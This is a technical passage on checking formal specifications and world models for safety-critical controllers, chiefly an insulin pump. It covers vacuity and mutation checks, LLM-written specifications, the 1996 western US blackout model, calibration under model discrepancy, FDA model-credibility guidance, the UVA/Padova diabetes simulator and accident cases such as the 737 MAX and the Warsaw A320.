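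### Checks that software can run alone

Software can find several kinds of mistake before an expert sees the text. The simplest check is for *consistency*. A set of rules is consistent if at least one run of the system satisfies all of them. These two are inconsistent:

- The pump delivers background insulin at all times.
- The pump delivers no insulin during its first ten minutes.

Consistency is a weak condition, as two rules from the previous section show:

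- When the sensor goes silent, the alarm sounds within 15 minutes.
- The alarm never sounds at night.

These rules are consistent, because a run in which the sensor never fails at night satisfies both. But the controller can't prevent the sensor from failing at night. A specification is *realisable* if some controller can satisfy it whatever the surroundings do, and this one isn't. A controller's actions can also depend only on what has happened so far, so no controller can follow the rule "The alarm sounds ten minutes before the sensor fails", even though the rule is consistent.

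Software can check realisability by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. The surroundings move, the controller responds, and the software searches for a strategy with which the controller always wins. If there is none, the software can show how the surroundings win, in this case with a sensor failure at 3 a.m. A clinician can understand that example without reading either formula.

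An analyst can make the rules realisable by adding the assumption that the sensor never fails at night. The check then passes, but the assumption is false, and the alarm rule now says nothing about the night. A rule that holds only because its condition never occurs is *vacuous*. The same thing can happen by accident:

- Rule: when the sensor goes silent, the alarm sounds within 15 minutes.
- World model: the sensor sends a reading every five minutes without fail.

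The verifier proves the rule, but it would also prove it for a pump with no alarm. To detect this, the software replaces "the alarm sounds" with something impossible and runs the proof again. If the rule still holds, the condition that should trigger the alarm never occurs in the model. The cause may be a missing behaviour in the model, as here, or a badly defined label. For example, "sensor_silent" might become true only when the sensor sends an error message, which a sensor with a flat battery can't do.

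In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20% of formulas held vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design. In their experience, such a result always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. Chip engineers wrote those formulas, so the figure may not apply to rules that come from a clinic.

The last of these checks is *mutation*. The analyst deliberately introduces a wrong behaviour and sees whether the specification rules it out:

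- Rule: when the sensor goes silent, the alarm sounds within 15 minutes.
- Wrong behaviour: the alarm beeps once after ten minutes and then stays quiet all night.

The beep satisfies the rule, so the rule is too weak. The clinicians may want the alarm to continue until someone responds.

To test the specification, the analyst can build each unsafe command that the experts listed in their STPA into a controller and run the verifier. If a faulty controller passes, the specification has no effective rule against a hazard that the experts named. The analyst must still check each controller that passes, because some changes are harmless, such as an alarm that sounds after nine minutes instead of ten.

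A limit on probability needs a slightly different test, since no single run can break a 1% limit. The analyst changes the controller inside the world model and has the verifier recalculate the risk. A controller that never gives insulin is a good first choice.

### Scoring a specification against examples

Lahiri turns the idea of mutation into a score. He starts with a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a correct output, and defines two properties:

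- A specification is *sound* with respect to the tests if every pair satisfies it, so that it rejects no correct output.
- It is *complete* to the extent that it rejects the pairs when the software replaces their outputs with wrong ones. The score is the fraction of these wrong outputs that it detects.

Amazon and Lahiri use "soundness" differently. In Amazon's figures for its policy checker, soundness measures how rarely the checker approves a wrong answer. Under Lahiri's definitions, approving wrong outputs is a failure of completeness.

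His main example is the GPT-4 specification for common elements that misled expert reviewers in the previous section. Apart from a ban on repeats, it consists of one line:

x in result ⇒ x in both lists

Take the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, for which the correct result is 2, 3. The specification accepts this, so it is sound on this test. Now try four wrong results:

| Wrong result | With ⇒ | With ⇔ |
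|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected |

The original specification catches two of the four, so it scores 50%. The arrow should have been an equivalence (⇔), which also requires every element in both lists to appear in the result. With that change, the score rises to 100%. Across all the specifications, the automated scores exposed three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the human reviewers had missed.

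Kaufman and Murali used almost the same problem. Their participants had to spot assertions that reject a correct output, which are unsound in Lahiri's terms. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the unsound assertion requires the result [1, 1] instead of [1], and only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised that it was wrong. The other assertion is sound, and 92% recognised it as correct, but an empty list also satisfies it. Participants rated completeness separately, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a mutation-based score.

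This scoring would also catch the drafted alarm rule whose 15 steps came to 75 minutes. That rule passes the first three automatic checks because it is consistent, some controller can satisfy it, and its condition occurs. Suppose a nurse records a correct case in which the sensor fails at 2:00 and the alarm sounds at 2:10. The software moves the alarm to 2:40, and the run still satisfies the rule. The nurse can tell that 40 minutes is too long without knowing what a step is.

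The analyst can do all this before anyone has built a controller, but the score depends heavily on the examples. A few tests may miss correct behaviour that the specification wrongly forbids, and random changes to the outputs may look nothing like the mistakes that people and programs make. Real faults are a better source of incorrect behaviour. In a collection of hundreds of real bugs from Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught about one in eight. For an insulin pump, reports of past incidents could supply the faults.

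### Putting cases in front of the expert

The remaining checks need an expert's answers. She judges a concrete case, and the software compares her judgement with what the formal text allows.

One method is to *animate* the model, running it step by step and showing what happens. The endocrinologist chooses a meal at 12:30 and a bike ride at 14:00, and watches the glucose curve. If glucose returns to normal ten minutes after the ride, she knows the model is wrong, because exercise can affect insulin sensitivity for hours. She could easily miss the same error in a table of probabilities. But animation shows one run at a time, and people tend to try the cases they already have in mind.

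A verifier can search for cases that nobody would think to try. When a controller fails, the verifier can often return a *counterexample*, a run that breaks the specification. The analyst shows it to the expert as a story: the patient ate at noon, took a correcting dose at 14:00, cycled at 14:30 and had severe low blood sugar at 15:10. The expert then has to decide what is at fault:

- If this could happen and would be dangerous, the controller needs to change.
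- If it could happen but would be acceptable, the specification is too strict.
- If it could never happen, the world model allows too much.

The third answer needs a reason, and "I've never seen that" is a weaker one than "the pump's hardware prevents it".

A controller that passes deserves the same scrutiny. One of Hurley's participants imagined the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a good way to find gaps in a specification. A verifier can look for these gaps systematically by searching for the worst run the rules still allow.

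Hurley and colleagues suggest having software use the margins that signal temporal logic provides to find borderline cases, which are runs that barely satisfy the rule. For the definition that counts an episode as severe only after 15 minutes, the software would show the endocrinologist a night with four dips of 14 minutes each. If she finds that night unacceptable, she has found the loophole before a controller could exploit it.

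Borderline cases test one reading of a sentence. When a sentence has several plausible readings, it is more efficient to choose cases on which they differ. "The alarm must sound within 15 minutes after the sensor stops sending readings" could mean at least three things:

- A: the alarm must sound within 15 minutes of every interruption, however short.
- B: the alarm must sound within 15 minutes, but only if the sensor stays silent that long.
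- C: as B, and the alarm must then continue until readings resume.

| Night to show the expert | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings stop at 2:00 and resume at 2:05, with no alarm | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Readings stop at 2:00 for the night, and the alarm sounds only from 2:10 to 2:11 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Readings stop at 2:00 for the night, with no alarm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

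Asking the nurse about the third night wastes her time, because all three readings give the same answer. Her answers about the first two nights are enough to tell the readings apart, and they can also show that all three are wrong. If she rejects both nights, she wants an alarm that sounds for short interruptions and keeps sounding, which none of A, B and C requires.

TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri helped develop, applies this method to programming. A language model writes several candidate programs from a short description, and the tool looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user an input with a possible output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". For example, if the description asks for the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might propose that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user can rule out repeats by answering "no", and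 TiCoder then discards the programs that keep them.

TiCoder asks the user a few yes-or-no questions. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with the tool, and most preferred using it.

English explanations didn't help Kaufman and Murali's programmers, and Hurley's participants gained nothing significant from inventing their own examples. TiCoder may have helped more because software chose the examples and people only had to judge them, though the tasks were too different to be sure. Kaufman and Murali also watched ten developers think aloud and found that they mostly used counterexamples to confirm an existing suspicion, so a reviewer who suspects nothing may never look for one.

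The TiCoder result doesn't show that the method would work for clinicians or grid engineers, because the participants were programmers working on short benchmark problems. Each question had one input and one output, and a developer could usually see the right answer at once. A question about an insulin pump may involve a whole night of readings, and two endocrinologists may disagree about the answer. The study also measured whether people judged programs correctly, not whether the resulting specification was complete enough for a safety proof. Researchers running a trial with clinicians would need to plant known errors in a set of rules and count how many each method finds.

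The questions also distinguish only between readings that the software has generated. If all of these readings share a mistake, they give the same result wherever it applies, so the tool doesn't generate questions to test for it. Some cases should therefore come from incident reports and from the experts themselves.

### Requirements nobody thought of

Insulin loses strength when it gets too hot. Suppose nobody mentions this during the elicitation, so the world model has no variable for the insulin's temperature and the specification has no rule about it. The rules can still pass the checks for consistency, realisability and vacuity. Mutations change only the doses, alarms and readings already in the model. The tests record the same variables, and a verifier can't construct a counterexample involving heat without a temperature variable. Questions that distinguish between interpretations of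 a statement don't help either, because nobody has made a statement about heat.

An expert may still think of a missing requirement by chance. A nurse who watches a simulated day at the beach might remember a patient whose insulin spoiled in the sun, so it is worth leaving time in these sessions for talk unrelated to the case on the screen. But no check in this group can reveal a missing requirement if there is no hint of it in the formal text or in what the people in the room know. Hurley and colleagues quote Leveson's view that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, a specification can pass every check described here and still lack a rule that would have prevented an accident. Data from real patients may expose some of these gaps, for instance if glucose repeatedly stays high on hot afternoons when the model predicts that it will fall.

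## Checking the model against the real system

On 10 August 1996, the power grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost electricity. The region's utilities used a shared mathematical model to plan the grid and study how to run it. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, ran the day's events through that model, and the simulated grid stayed stable.

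### What the grid model got wrong

The trouble began when a 500-kilovolt line sagged close to a tree and shorted. Its power moved to other lines, and about five minutes later two of those failed. Protection equipment at the McNary hydroelectric plant then malfunctioned and began to switch off thirteen generators. Power swung back and forth across the grid about once every four seconds. Such swings normally die away, but these grew. The lines between Oregon and California disconnected 75 seconds after the first generator switched off.

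Engineers describe such swings by their damping, which is positive when the swings shrink and negative when they grow. Just before the break-up, the recorded damping was −7.62%, so each swing was about 60% larger than the one before. In the standard model, the damping was about 8%, so each swing was about 40% smaller than the one before.

Kosterev and colleagues had to make five changes before the model behaved like the grid:

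- A direct-current line carries power from the Columbia River to Los Angeles. The model gave it two terminals and simplified controls, but the real line had four terminals, and its controls made the swings worse.
- Automatic controls at three hydroelectric plants raised their output to replace the lost generators, which put more strain on the lines. Planners usually left these controls out.
- The model assumed that large steam turbines respond at once when the grid's frequency drops. Many take minutes. With this corrected, the simulated drop in frequency, previously only 60% of the real one, matched closely.
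- The voltage controls on generators along the lower Columbia were missing or wrong.
- The model used one simple formula for electricity demand in the Northwest and Canada. On a hot Saturday, much of that demand came from the motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

| Stage | Recorded swings per second and damping | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266, about 0% | 0.247, 0% |
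| After the plants raise their output | 0.242, −2.66% | 0.237, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217, −7.62% | 0.208, −6.35% |

Experts had known about most of these errors. In a comment printed with the paper, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote that a working group had reported nearly all of them some years earlier, with the direct-current line as a possible exception. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the group's recommendations had won approval but nobody had carried them out. Elicitation had worked, in other words, and the knowledge still hadn't reached the model. (After the blackout, western power plants had to test their equipment and update the results every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).)

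Three engineers at the consultancy Powertech Labs reproduced the same blackout with a different model, one without motors. They assumed that more of the demand draws constant power whatever the voltage. This assumption and the addition of the plants' automatic controls lowered the damping from 8.1% to about −3%. The engineers concluded that retuning the stabilisers at three power plants in Southern California would have prevented the instability. Kosterev's team agreed that stabilisers needed attention, but favoured extra capacitors in the Northwest, based on its own simulations.

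Both models fitted the recording, so it couldn't be used to tell which was right. Kosterev and colleagues objected that Powertech had chosen its loads to produce the damping, without regard to what was running that day, and that a good fit for one condition may be a bad fit for another. They also changed their own loads last, when their simulation still had too much damping, but they had a physical reason, since it was hot and people had their air conditioning on. Years later, Kosterev (2013) was still cautious about load models, writing that engineers can tune them to reproduce past events accurately, but that they predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

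### Confirmed but never verified

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. By "verify" they mean "establish as true", so their argument doesn't apply to a verifier's proof inside a model. They accept that people can prove things about purely formal systems, because such systems are closed, meaning that everything that affects the result is in the symbols.

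Natural systems are open, meaning that some of the inputs to a model of them have to be inferred. A groundwater model, for example, needs a value for how easily water passes through blocks of rock that may be kilometres wide, but geologists measure this at a much smaller scale and have to infer the rest. If the model's predictions are wrong, the fault may lie in its main idea or in one of these inferences.

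A correct prediction doesn't prove that a model is right either. Oreskes and colleagues give the example "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." A visitor who finds the author at home revising can't conclude that it is raining. Similarly, a different model might have made the same correct prediction, as in the case of the blackout. Two errors in one model can also cancel out without anyone noticing.

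The past may also be a poor guide to the future. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies in which researchers later checked the forecasts of hydrological models. None of the models had predicted accurately, and some had relied on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

They conclude that observations can only *confirm* a model, and only to a degree. The more tests a model passes, and the more varied those tests are, the more likely it is to have no serious flaw.

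Modellers disagree about how much this matters. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential and others called it impossible. The usual answer to Oreskes and colleagues is that a model needs to be accurate enough for a stated use, not true in every respect, and people can test whether it is accurate enough. A glucose model might predict resting adults' blood sugar overnight to within 1 millimole per litre. That may be good enough for setting a night alarm, but the same model could be useless for a patient who is cycling.

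Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this answer. Some modellers of a planned nuclear waste store in Nevada had said that a model needed only to be "adequate" to show compliance with federal regulations. That leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. It is also tempting to relax the required accuracy once the model clearly can't reach it, and somebody has to decide what is acceptable.

These are good objections to a vague or movable standard, but they don't show that a fixed one is meaningless. An analyst can fix the standard by writing down the model's use, the conditions and the required accuracy before comparing the model with data. A model that uses ranges instead of single values is also more likely to pass. The warning about the future still applies, since this year's records can't show that a patient will take up cycling next year.

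### Fitting a wrong model

Analysts often *calibrate* a model, which means adjusting its parameters until its output fits the data. If the model has the wrong form, this can give a wrong answer with great confidence. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows how with a simple machine that turns effort into work. The model is

work = β · effort

where β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction, so if *x* is the effort, it actually delivers

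0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At low effort the friction hardly matters, and the efficiency is 0.65, the true value of β. The table shows the results of fitting the straight-line model to measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4.

| Number of measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

The true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than 6 with 91, so the extra data have made the analyst more certain of a wrong number. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts measured, and it settles at 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6.

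In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools, and its temperature peaks at 12.17. An analyst fits a slightly wrong formula to 91 measurements taken before, during and after the peak, and estimates the peak at 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the safety limit were 12, the fitted model would give a probability of about 97% that the object stays below it, although the real object exceeds it.

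The same thing can happen with a glucose model that has no variable for exercise. Suppose the analyst fits it to the records of patients who sometimes cycle. The estimate of insulin sensitivity will then be too high for rest days and too low for cycling days. More records of the same kind will narrow the range around the estimate without correcting it.

In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding a term for the *model discrepancy*, the difference between reality and the model's output that remains even with the best parameter values. For the machine, this gives

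measurement = βx + δ(x) + measurement error

where δ is an unknown function. They describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, which here favours smooth curves that are as likely to lie above zero as below it. The analyst then estimates β and δ together.

This works well for predictions within the range of the data. At an effort of 1.5, the predictions are right and improve with more measurements. But the estimate of β becomes much less precise, more data don't narrow it, and it still misses 0.65. Predictions far outside the measured range also fail, because the data contain no information about δ there.

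The reason is that many pairs of β and δ fit equally well. At an effort of 2, the machine delivers 1.18. If β is 0.65, the model gives 1.30 and δ must be −0.12. If β is 0.5, the model gives 1.00 and δ must be +0.18. δ can make up the difference in the same way at every other effort, so even unlimited data can't show which pair is correct. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) still lists this as a serious drawback of the method for anyone who wants the parameter itself.

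An engineer can choose between them because she knows that friction never adds work. A δ of +0.18 would mean that the machine delivers more than its efficiency allows, so β can't be 0.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) put this kind of knowledge into the calculation by requiring δ to be zero and flat at zero effort, and falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. They recovered the true efficiency only with such realistic assumptions.

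Experts may not be able to supply quantitative conditions on the slope of an unknown discrepancy. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) points out that these are hard to obtain, and proposes conditions on the discrepancy's total instead. If the analyst assumes that the discrepancy averages zero over efforts from 0.2 to 4, the estimate of β is about 0.574, hardly better than ignoring the discrepancy. The method gives exactly 0.65 if the analyst enters the correct total loss over that range, but anyone who knew that total would already know most of the answer.

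For the insulin model, then, the endocrinologist needs to say how wrong the model could be, in which direction, and when. A statement such as "After exercise, glucose falls further than the model predicts, and the effect can last into the night" makes a discrepancy term useful.

### Widening the model until it covers the recordings

Just as a sound abstraction has to cover the detailed model, the detailed model has to cover the real system, and analysts can test this against recordings. *Conformance* is a defined relation between those recordings and the behaviour that the model allows. Two versions are common:

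- *Trace conformance*: the model, given the same inputs, can reproduce each recorded run from start to finish.
- *Reachable-set conformance*: at each moment, every recorded value lies within the set of values that the model can reach by then.

Any model with trace conformance also has reachable-set conformance, but the reverse doesn't hold. Researchers tested trace conformance when they checked whether language models' TLA+ specifications could reproduce the recorded runs of real programs.

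Suppose a model predicts that a resting patient's glucose stays constant overnight. The clinic has three recordings, each two hours long and starting at 8 millimoles per litre. (The figures are invented.)

| Night | Start | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | Hourly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.9 | +0.2, −0.3 |
| B | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.9 | −0.2, +0.1 |
| C | 8.0 | 8.1 | 7.5 | +0.1, −0.6 |

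The model reproduces none of them, so the analyst widens it by letting glucose change each hour by any amount within a range. For trace conformance, the range must include every hourly change in the table, so it runs from −0.6 to +0.2.

Reachable-set conformance can be met with a narrower range of hourly changes. The lowest value after one hour is 7.8, so the model must allow a fall of 0.2 in an hour. The lowest value after two hours is 7.5, which the model can reach with two hourly falls of 0.25. A range from −0.25 to +0.2 therefore covers every value in the table.

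Over an eight-hour night, glucose could fall to 3.2 with trace conformance, but only to 6.0 with reachable-set conformance. If the limit is 4, the patient is safe only in the second model. The recordings can't show which model is right, because they stop after two hours, too soon to tell whether glucose can fall by 0.6 several hours in a row. They need to be at least as long as the period the proof covers.

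The choice also depends on the requirement. Reachable-set conformance is enough for "glucose is above 4 at every hour", which concerns one moment at a time, but not for "glucose never falls by more than 0.5 in an hour". The narrower model satisfies the second requirement because its glucose never falls by more than 0.25 in an hour, but the patient's glucose fell by more than 0.5 in an hour on night C.

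Before widening the model, the analyst should find out what happened on night C. If the patient had been drinking, alcohol may explain the fall in glucose, and adding a variable for it would keep the model narrow on other nights. Widening alone can always achieve conformance, because a model in which glucose can take any value at any time conforms to every recording. But no controller could pass in that model. A report of conformance therefore means little unless it includes how wide the model had to become.

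A model that covers every recorded night may still not cover the next one. Suppose a single number sets the model's width, and the analyst makes it just large enough to cover *n* recorded nights. If the nights are independent draws from the same population, the chance that the next one falls outside the model is at most 1/(*n* + 1). With three nights, that limit is 25%. To be 95% confident that no more than one night in a thousand falls outside, the analyst needs about 3,000 nights.

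Nights from the same patient aren't independent, so 3,000 nights from ten patients give much weaker evidence about a new patient than one night from each of 3,000 patients. Nights at rest, however many, give no evidence about a night after cycling, or about a new controller that gives insulin at times when the old one never did.

### Bounds on the gap between simulation and reality

Recent work tries to turn this comparison into a number with a stated confidence. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) widens a simple model by an amount that depends on the current state and action. If *f* is the simple model, *x* the state and *u* the action, the method finds a function γ such that the more realistic system's average next state lies within

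f(x, u) ± γ(x, u)

The margin for glucose could thus be small while a patient sleeps and larger just after a dose. The method takes samples at some states and covers the states in between by using a limit on how quickly the behaviour can change from one state to the next. Each variable has two sources of statistical error, and the chances of error add up. With three variables and a 0.5% chance of each error, the bound holds for all three with at least 97% probability.

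The result has two limits for safety work. The bound applies to the average next state, so an unusually bad next state may fall outside it. The "realistic system" that supplies the samples is also a detailed simulator, so there is still a second gap between that simulator and the world.

A single worst-case margin also doesn't show how often the simulator is badly wrong. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) estimates how a simulator's error varies across scenarios. For a glucose simulator, a scenario might be one patient eating one kind of meal. In each scenario, the analyst compares a batch of real results with a batch of simulated ones and makes a cautious estimate of the error to allow for the small number of real results. Sorting these estimates gives a curve that can show, for instance, that the error is at most 1.5 millimoles per litre in 90% of scenarios.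 The guarantee holds for a finite number of samples and needs no assumptions about how the simulator works, but new scenarios have to come from the same population as the old ones.

Other methods use many simulated trials and a few real ones to estimate how well a controller will perform in reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) compares two earlier approaches. One assumes a limit on the gap between simulated and real performance and adds it to the simulated result, so the guarantee depends on that assumption. The other, SureSim, measures the gap with paired trials. In each pair, a robot does the same task from the same starting position in the simulator and in reality.

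Paired trials work best when the gap between simulation and reality is constant, so a simulator with a steady error can support a tighter guarantee than one that is right on average. Suppose a robot places boxes 2 centimetres from their target on average in simulation, and in 50 paired trials it is always 1 centimetre further off in reality. The analyst can then run thousands of simulated trials and add 1 centimetre to the result. If the difference varies between −4 and +4 centimetres, its average may be zero, but establishing that takes many more real trials.

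All of these methods need some contact with the real system or a good stand-in for it. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports that error margins calculated from simulated data alone can fail on real images. It tests a neural network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from an image. The researchers used 1,000 synthetic images to calculate error margins that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On real photographs taken under a bright lamp that imitates the sun, the margins for one version of the network contained the true orientation only 9–13% of the time. Under softer light, the figure was 21–27%.

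To reach 90% again under the bright lamp, the margin would have to be five to six times as wide. It would then include about 78% of all possible orientations, which would make it almost useless for steering. The drop below 90% was not an error in the statistical method, which guarantees 90% only for images like those used to set the margins.

### How regulators grade a model

The amount of evidence a model needs depends on its use. Regulators of medical devices have a procedure for deciding how much is enough, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 as the V&V 40 standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in guidance issued in November 2023.

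The manufacturer begins with the question it wants to answer, such as whether a controller is safe enough for a first trial in people. It then defines the model's *context of use*, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. Next, it rates the risk of relying on the model by combining *influence* and *decision consequence*. Influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the combined risk, the stronger the evidence for the model must be.

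The ratings below are illustrations rather than official ones.

| Use of a glucose model | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of ten controllers to develop first | Low, since the chosen one faces further tests | Lost time | Checks on the code and a rough match with published data |
| Replacing animal trials before a supervised trial in people | High for this step | Moderate, because clinicians watch the patients | Comparison with separate data from people with diabetes |
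| Proving a 1% risk limit for a pump that patients use alone | Very high | A patient could die | Comparison with the pump's intended users over whole days, with enough low blood sugar to test the model's rare events |

V&V 40 breaks the evidence into factors, such as the quality of the software, the accuracy of the inputs, the choice of test subjects and how closely the test conditions resemble the intended use. The manufacturer sets a goal for each factor that suits the risk. For test subjects, the goal could range from a single person to a sample that spans everyone who will use the device.

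The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or physiology, but not stand-alone machine-learning models. It accepts several kinds of evidence, including laboratory tests, studies in living subjects and comparisons between virtual and real populations. It treats a good fit to the calibration data as weaker evidence than good predictions of new data. For example, a straight line fits the simple machine's data fairly well, but that fit doesn't establish that the line will predict new data well.

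Neither document sets a universal pass mark. The manufacturer proposes and defends the goals, and the FDA decides whether to accept them. This answers Oreskes and colleagues' question of who decides what is acceptable, although the answer is only as good as the regulator's judgement. A safety proof would also have to meet a demanding standard under this approach, because when a proof replaces real-world tests, its world model has about as much influence on the decision as a model can have.

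### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

In 2008, a decade before V&V 40, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin controllers. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, the simulator combines equations for glucose, insulin and digestion with models of sensor and pump errors. Its 300 virtual patients are divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. It can simulate a day of treatment in under two seconds.

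According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, the developers fitted the equations to measurements from 204 healthy people, so they had to adapt the result to diabetes. They then checked that the virtual patients' glucose rose and fell after meals much as it does in real people with type 1 diabetes.

That was reasonable evidence for a limited use, because trials in people still followed and a controller that fails badly on virtual patients probably shouldn't be tried on real ones. The 2012 review *Diabetes Technology* states that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in patients, and it recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs.

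The 2008 simulator produced low blood sugar too rarely, an error that matters a great deal for the insulin specification. *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that low blood sugar was much more frequent in closed-loop trials. Healthy people's blood sugar seldom falls very low after a meal, so the original measurements may have contained little information about what happens when it does.

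Resalat and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, describe the revision of 2013:

- Below a certain glucose level, the effect of insulin no longer follows the same simple relationship as above it.
- The model includes glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar when it gets too low.
- The virtual patients have new settings for how much insulin they take for food and for high readings, which makes their glucose after meals more realistic.

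The first two changes add missing mechanisms. Widening the ranges of the old parameters could have reproduced some of the same low glucose values, but it would also have made the model less precise at glucose levels where it already worked. The developers then compared the revised simulator with glucose traces from a clinical trial.

The simulator still did not account for the time of day. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, a virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast and at dinner got exactly the same glucose curve. Real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day, and many have a rise in glucose around dawn. A 2017 version added both effects. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the change as extending the simulator's "domain of validity" from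 single meals to several. The earlier versions were therefore not fit for testing a controller over 24 hours, the period in the insulin specification.

All three versions would have had trouble with a patient who went cycling. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* noted in 2022 that the simulator didn't model physical activity, so a controller could do well on all 300 virtual patients without having been tested on exercise.

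Resalat and colleagues built a separate simulator that includes exercise, using data from 20 people with type 1 diabetes. To validate it, they created virtual twins of the same 20 people and compared how long the twins and the real patients spent within their target glucose range. This is a useful check that the equations can describe exercise at all, but it is weaker evidence about other patients. Time within the target range is also a poor measure of how often glucose would fall severely low.

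## What a proof is worth when the model is wrong

The diabetes simulator left out exercise, so a proof that a dosing controller is safe for the simulated patients would not protect a real patient on a bike ride. The proof would still be valid, and it would rule out every failure that the simulator can represent. Its value depends on which errors the model contains, how often they matter, and whether the controller's actions lead to situations the model gets wrong.

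### Kinds of misspecification

| Kind | Insulin example | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | The model has no exercise | A server crashed because its proof did not cover memory use |
| Wrong parameter | One unit lowers glucose by up to 3 millimoles per litre, not 2 | The same server reserved too little space for incoming messages |
| Wrong boundary | The model ends at the pump and leaves out the tube, which can kink | A database assumed a reliable network but ran on one that loses and repeats messages |
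| False assumption about people | Nobody injects extra insulin by hand | Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not react as the safety assessment assumed |
| Wrong requirement | The specification limits only low blood sugar | A low-pressure alarm stayed silent when somebody cut off a water supply |

The first three cases come from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, in which Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in programs that already had proofs.

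Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both crashes, an automatic flight-control system called MCAS activated when it should not have. The hazard assessments had assumed that pilots would recognise this and respond in a certain way. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) expressed concern in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the pilots' responses had not matched this assumption. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews had faced multiple alarms and alerts at the same time, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. People's reactions to a fault can depend on everything else it sets off, so an analyst who asks experts only about the fault itself may get the wrong answer.

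O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, part of the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes an alarm on a water supply that firefighters relied on. The alarm was supposed to warn that they needed another source. Somebody closed off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm never sounded.

In this case, the location of the error depends on how the engineers write the requirement. If they require the alarm to sound when the pressure is low, the requirement is wrong. If they require it to sound when the supply is unavailable, the requirement is right, but they are wrong to assume that pressure always drops when the supply fails. The second version is better because an engineer can test that assumption by closing a valve.

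Evidence on how often specifications cause failures is old and limited. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 control-system incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, compared with 15% for design and implementation. The analysis dates from 1995, although HSE's *Out of control* (2003) says the findings still apply. The incidents may not be typical, because HSE used them to show that people could have prevented obvious defects.

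### The landing at Warsaw

Easterbrook's account of the 1993 Lufthansa accident has the computer rely on pulses from the wheels before it allows reverse thrust. The official Polish account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), describes three separate conditions:

| Braking device | What it does | When the aircraft allowed it |
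|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Panels rise from the wings and destroy their lift | Both main landing gears compressed, or the wheels on both turning at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Redirect the engines' thrust forwards | Both main landing gears compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Slow the wheels | The wheels on both main gears turning at more than 80% of a reference speed |

The crew expected a light headwind and some crosswind. Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. But a weather front was crossing the airport, and the wind was now behind them. The aircraft came in at 172 knots over the ground, with one wing low to counter the crosswind.

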